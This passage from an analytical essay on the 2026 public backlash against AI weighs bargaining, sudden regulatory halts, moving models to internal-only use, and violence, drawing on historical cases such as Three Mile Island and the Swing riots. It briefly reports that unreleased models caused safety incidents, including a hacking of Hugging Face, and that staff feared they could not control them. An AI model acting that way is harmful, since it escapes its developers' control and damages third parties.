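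Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that require human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue that would also subsidize human participation. They describe limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They also want better measurements, such as the share of large companies' decisions that AI makes. Mohseni similarly recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power behind AI still requires people. These measurements would be cheap, and the public needs to notice that its leverage is shrinking in time to defend it.

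### What resistance in 2026 says about disempowerment

The moratoria, strikes and ballot results of 2026 refute the idea that the public would simply watch, but they are weak evidence about whether people will be disempowered. Companies still needed workers, customers and sites nearly everywhere that year, so people who expect disempowerment and people who don't should both have predicted that resistance would sometimes work.

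The present resistance is equally consistent with people later losing their leverage and with their keeping it. Counting protests won't show which is happening, because protests could become rare either when people are content or when they have given up.

A better measure is what comparable acts of refusal achieve as automation advances. Ports would be a good place to test this, since the same union can strike at terminals with very different levels of automation. If automated terminals keep most of their cargo moving during strikes, and workers there win less in later contracts, then labor's leverage is falling as predicted. That result would surprise few people, and it would not settle whether the public loses leverage overall, because people might make up for the loss through politics.

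A more decisive test would be whether political demands still succeed after the public has lost its economic leverage, as in a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and has little need for its residents' labor. If voters there can still pass a law that costs those companies a great deal, and the state enforces it for years, the fourth premise is wrong. If popular measures there keep failing or go unenforced, while similar measures succeed in states that still depend on wages, the disempowerment argument gains strong support.

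No such state exists yet, but some counties come closer. Loudoun County in Virginia gets a large part of its tax revenue from data centers, and its board still voted to pause new ones. That is evidence against the argument, but only mild evidence, because the pause doesn't affect existing data centers or the taxes they pay, and Loudoun's residents still have jobs and pay taxes.

Losing influence temporarily is also different from losing it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. It therefore matters how hard it is to reverse a decision to automate. Commonwealth Bank could cancel its job cuts quickly because the staff were still there and knew the work. A bank that had closed its call centers ten years earlier would have to find a building and recruit and train people, perhaps with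 nobody left who remembered how to do the job.

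## How a backlash could unfold

A backlash is broad, organized opposition that seeks to stop or reverse AI deployment, not merely to change its terms. The data center votes of 2026 came close to one, but they concerned only where companies build. If the opposition spreads to AI itself, events could unfold in at least four ways. Developers and employers could win acceptance by offering better terms. An accident could lead governments to halt some uses of AI suddenly. Companies could move their work to places where the public can't see or refuse it. Or the conflict could turn violent. All four have happened with earlier technologies, and they slowed those technologies by very different amounts.

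### Bargaining slows deployment and shares the gains

Bargaining starts when people who can harm a company ask for better terms, and the company finds it cheaper to pay than to fight. If it works, the opposition never becomes a backlash. West Coast dockworkers made such a deal in 1960, as American coal miners had in 1950. The miners' leader, John L. Lewis, accepted machines in the mines, and in return the owners financed a health and pension fund with a payment on every ton of coal, 30 cents at first and 40 cents from 1952. Because the payments depended on tonnage, replacing a miner with a machine did not reduce the fund's income.

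Over the next ten years the number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 to about 170,000, while output fell by only about a fifth. The bargain did not slow mechanization and probably sped it up. It shared the gains less reliably than the miners had hoped. Coal lost customers to oil and gas, nonunion mines that paid nothing into the fund undercut the mines that did, and in the early 1960s the fund ended health coverage for many miners who had long been out of work.

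Bargaining over AI would probably delay each system until the talks ended, then speed up its adoption once staff agreed to it. A payment tied to how much AI a company uses, like the coal owners' payment per ton, would be more durable than one tied to its payroll. But someone has to negotiate it while workers still have labor to withhold, and competitors outside the agreement would have to pay too.

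### An accident brings a sudden halt

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Even so, for almost a year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors to operate, and it did not grant the next full-power license until August 1980. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

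Three Mile Island was only partly to blame for those three decades. Orders for new reactors had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, enough to double every ten years, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. Construction costs and interest rates were also rising. The accident made reactors look like an even worse investment, and the rule changes that followed added to the cost of those still under construction.

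Nuclear generation grew from 255 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to 577 billion in 1990, as utilities finished many of the reactors they had started. The halt in new projects took more than a decade to show up in total generation.

From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops or foods, although no accident with the technology had prompted the halt and no law required it. National governments blocked the applications, and in June 1999 five of them declared that they would keep doing so until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing the products.

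A failure that had little to do with AI could lead to a halt in AI deployment if it destroyed trust in the officials who vouch for AI. Something similar happened with genetically modified food in Europe, where it had caused no outbreak of illness. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. Many Europeans stopped believing official assurances about food, and campaigners and supermarkets turned that distrust against genetically modified crops.

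Europe kept importing genetically modified soybeans for animal feed because it had approved them before the moratorium. Elsewhere, farmers increased the area they planted with modified crops from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. But the effect in Europe outlasted the moratorium. In 2015 the EU let member countries ban growing these crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

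These cases suggest that a halt after an AI accident would first stop new approvals, while most existing systems and those in other countries kept running. California's suspension of Cruise's robotaxis was limited in the same way, on a smaller scale. How long a halt lasts probably depends on whether anyone still wants the product enough to push for its return. Utilities had little reason to fight for new reactors in 1979. AI companies had more than a billion users in 2026, so they would push hard to resume unless investors had already lost confidence. An accident during a financial slump could therefore damage the industry for much longer than the same accident during a boom.

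### Opposition moves AI out of sight

Companies can also respond to opposition by moving the disputed work elsewhere. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because too few people in Europe accepted the technology. AI developers can relocate data centers in much the same way.

A backlash sometimes shifts work from companies that care about their reputations to companies that care less. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. Clearview AI, whose methods had already caused an outcry, kept selling it to police and faced less competition.

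Unlike BASF, an AI developer can also use its strongest product itself. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that staff at the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models (the most capable ones) and keep them for internal use. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the companies could fix the safety problems, and others wanted them to stop training new models.

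The debate began because staff worried that they could not control the models, not because of public opinion. But a public backlash would also push companies toward keeping models for internal use, because a model that a company can't sell without a political fight may still be very useful to it for writing code and running experiments.

Anthropic already had a model like this in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, data generation and work as an agent, and had no plans to release it. The example shows that a model can speed up a developer's research without reaching a customer. The lack of release plans is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding from critics, because the company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to sell.

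Limits on public deployment may speed up research for a while. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computers to serve customers and 40% for research. If new rules cut customer use in half, the developer could move the freed 30% of its computers to research, which would then have 75% more computing. But the developer would have less customer revenue to pay for its next generation of computers. A developer with rich investors or a government contract could sustain the faster research for years, while one that depends on subscriptions would soon have to slow down.

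Keeping a model internal also "doesn't make it safe," as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The public has less leverage over an internal model than over anything else AI companies do, because the model has no users to boycott it and may not need a permit. A town could still refuse the building where the model runs, but it would have no way of knowing the model was there.

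### A company's delay is not a delay to the field

Even a developer that sincerely slows down may not slow AI much. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had, for safety reasons, postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

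The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, a delay of about 6% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate comes from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can check against a past example. Still, it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the delay to come close to six weeks.

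The gap is so large partly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so its staff could keep running smaller experiments and have better methods ready in January. Rivals also matter. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability on June 1 and its closest rival would reach it on June 22. If the leader stops all work for six weeks, it gets there on July 13, but the rival still gets there on June 22, so the world gains only three weeks. If the rival stops instead, the world gains no time because the leader still gets there on June 1.

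Rules that keep new models out of AI research do more. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The waits add up over several generations of models, but research continues during each wait with the best older model, which is only slightly behind.

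A boycott or scandal that hits one developer should therefore slow the whole field very little. An electricity shortage or a national rule affects many developers at once, so it can slow the field more even if the effect on each is small. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the field together.

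### Conflict turns violent

Farmworkers in southern and eastern England used to earn much of their winter income by threshing (beating grain loose from the stalks). Machines began to take over that work in the early 19th century. About 3,000 riots broke out between the summers of 1830 and 1832, according to a policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Rioters most often smashed threshing machines, but they also burned farm buildings and sent landowners threatening letters in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing".

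Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify parishes with the machines, and compared these with records of the riots. Riots were roughly twice as likely in parishes with machines. But farmers might have bought machines in places that were already tense, for instance because wages there were high. So the researchers also compared parishes by their share of heavy soil. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop early threshing machines handled best, so it influenced where farmers bought machines, but unrest could not have changed the soil. This comparison also pointed to the machines as an important cause.

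The result depends on the assumption that heavy soil led to riots only through the machines. Wheat farming might have caused unrest in other ways, perhaps by leaving more people without work in winter, so the result is strong evidence but not proof.

There was also less rioting in parishes where workers could find other jobs, and the machines had a larger effect on rioting where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families used to rely on. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said someone will always throw a match, so the thing to explain is why the forest was dry.

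The riots may have slowed technological change. An earlier working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that areas with riots adopted new technology and patented inventions more slowly for decades afterward. The abstract of the published article omits this finding, which is a reason to treat it with caution. The government responded to the riots by hanging 19 people and transporting about 500 to Australia.

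Violence over AI has been much rarer. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an apparent threat from a man who had been involved with a protest group that rejected violence. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) describes two attacks in April 2026. On April 6 someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Four days later a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

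The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). In July, the court scheduled a preliminary hearing, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), which also reported new information about the man's mental health. Ellis, Elinson and Li also found that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

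By September, local officials were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at meetings about data centers (Gliha and Freeman, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, 2026). The arrests alone don't show that residents were violent, since police may arrest someone for shouting. The same month, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and used graffiti to urge people to burn data centers (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, 2026).

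Some attacks on technology have little to do with AI. In 2025, demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies extremism, notes that it was not an AI data center and that the protests were about corruption, unemployment and inequality. Counting such cases as violence over AI would make that violence look more common than it is.

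GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found fear of technology is correlated with support for political violence among American adults. But most people who say in surveys that violence can be justified never commit any, and people who are afraid of many things may be more likely to say it can be justified. The Soufan Center (2026) reported that many groups critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home.

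Veilleux-Lepage argues that grievances are more likely to become violent when people feel a real harm and see no legitimate way to remedy it. AI can make this worse because it is often unclear who made the harmful decision. A worker replaced by software or a claimant rejected by an algorithm may never find out whom to blame, and some may then pick a visible target such as an executive, a councilor or a building. Veilleux-Lepage proposes this theory but does not test it.

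If the theory is right, developers and governments take a risk when they override local decisions, because residents who can vote down a data center have less reason to attack it. People who lose work to office software have no such vote. Treating peaceful opponents as extremists could also backfire. Researchers quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) warn against it and add that describing AI as inevitable can make people desperate.

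Violence would probably slow the spread of AI less than it slowed the spread of threshing machines. Threshing machines stood unguarded in barns, and a farmer whose neighbors had smashed one could go back to hiring those neighbors to thresh by hand. Data centers have guards, and their owners can move much of the work to other sites. The more likely effects are indirect. Frightened officials may refuse to approve projects or leave office, and frightened companies may hide more of what they do.

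### Does a backlash lower the risk from AI?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes would welcome a backlash because it could give people more time to prevent them. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Politicians are unlikely to agree to anything like that unless many voters demand it.

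A backlash can also make an industry more accountable. Nine months after Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they had learned that one operator's accident could ruin them all. The plants became more reliable too, with output rising from less than 60% of the maximum in 1979 to nearly 90% in 2000, though new management and longer experience also helped.

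Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and that people would lose great benefits. He wants to slow down through rules written for the purpose, but public anger may not produce those rules. American utilities that gave up on new reactors burned more coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more Americans than nuclear power has. Police who could no longer buy facial recognition from Amazon could still buy it from Clearview.

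Amodei and Lifland disagree more about pauses than about rules. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with this but supports it because he trusts the companies' own judgment even less. However, he thinks the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to reach safety by slowing down alone, whereas Amodei seems to expect a domestic slowdown to achieve much more.

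Most of the opposition in 2026 was about power bills, water, jobs and distrust, and rules that address those complaints may not affect the most dangerous uses of AI. A noise limit on data centers doesn't make a model easier to control. A ban on AI in customer service would protect some jobs, but might leave developers with more computing power for research. A shortage of data center sites does slow the field a little, but it slows careful and careless developers alike.

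A backlash seems likely to lower the risk if it produces rules that cover both internal use and rival companies, and if somebody uses the extra time for safety research. It could raise the risk if it mainly punishes the companies the public can see. Public anger makes both outcomes more likely, and the details would depend on which proposals were ready when politicians had to act. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

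### Signs of each path

These paths could overlap, and one can lead to another. For example, an accident might lead to a ban on public use, which would push developers toward internal use. People who then felt powerless might turn to violence. The following signs would help tell the paths apart.

| Path | What to watch for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Payments that rise with the use of AI, and terms that cover people not yet hired | A few union contracts, with weak terms on AI |
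| Sudden halt | Officials suspend a whole use of AI, not just one company's product | Suspensions of single companies, and pauses on data centers |
| Out of sight | A longer gap between a developer's first internal use of a model and its release | Reports of much stronger internal models, but no regular measurements |
| Violence | More attacks and threats, officials resigning over them, and fewer legal ways to object | Several serious incidents, which many AI-critical groups condemned |

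The number of protests is missing from the table because it could rise or fall on any of the four paths.

The gap between internal use and release would be the most useful sign to measure, because it is the hardest for outsiders to see. Amodei has proposed that developers complete a risk assessment every time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. If the law also made them publish those start dates, anyone could work out how far public models lagged behind internal ones.
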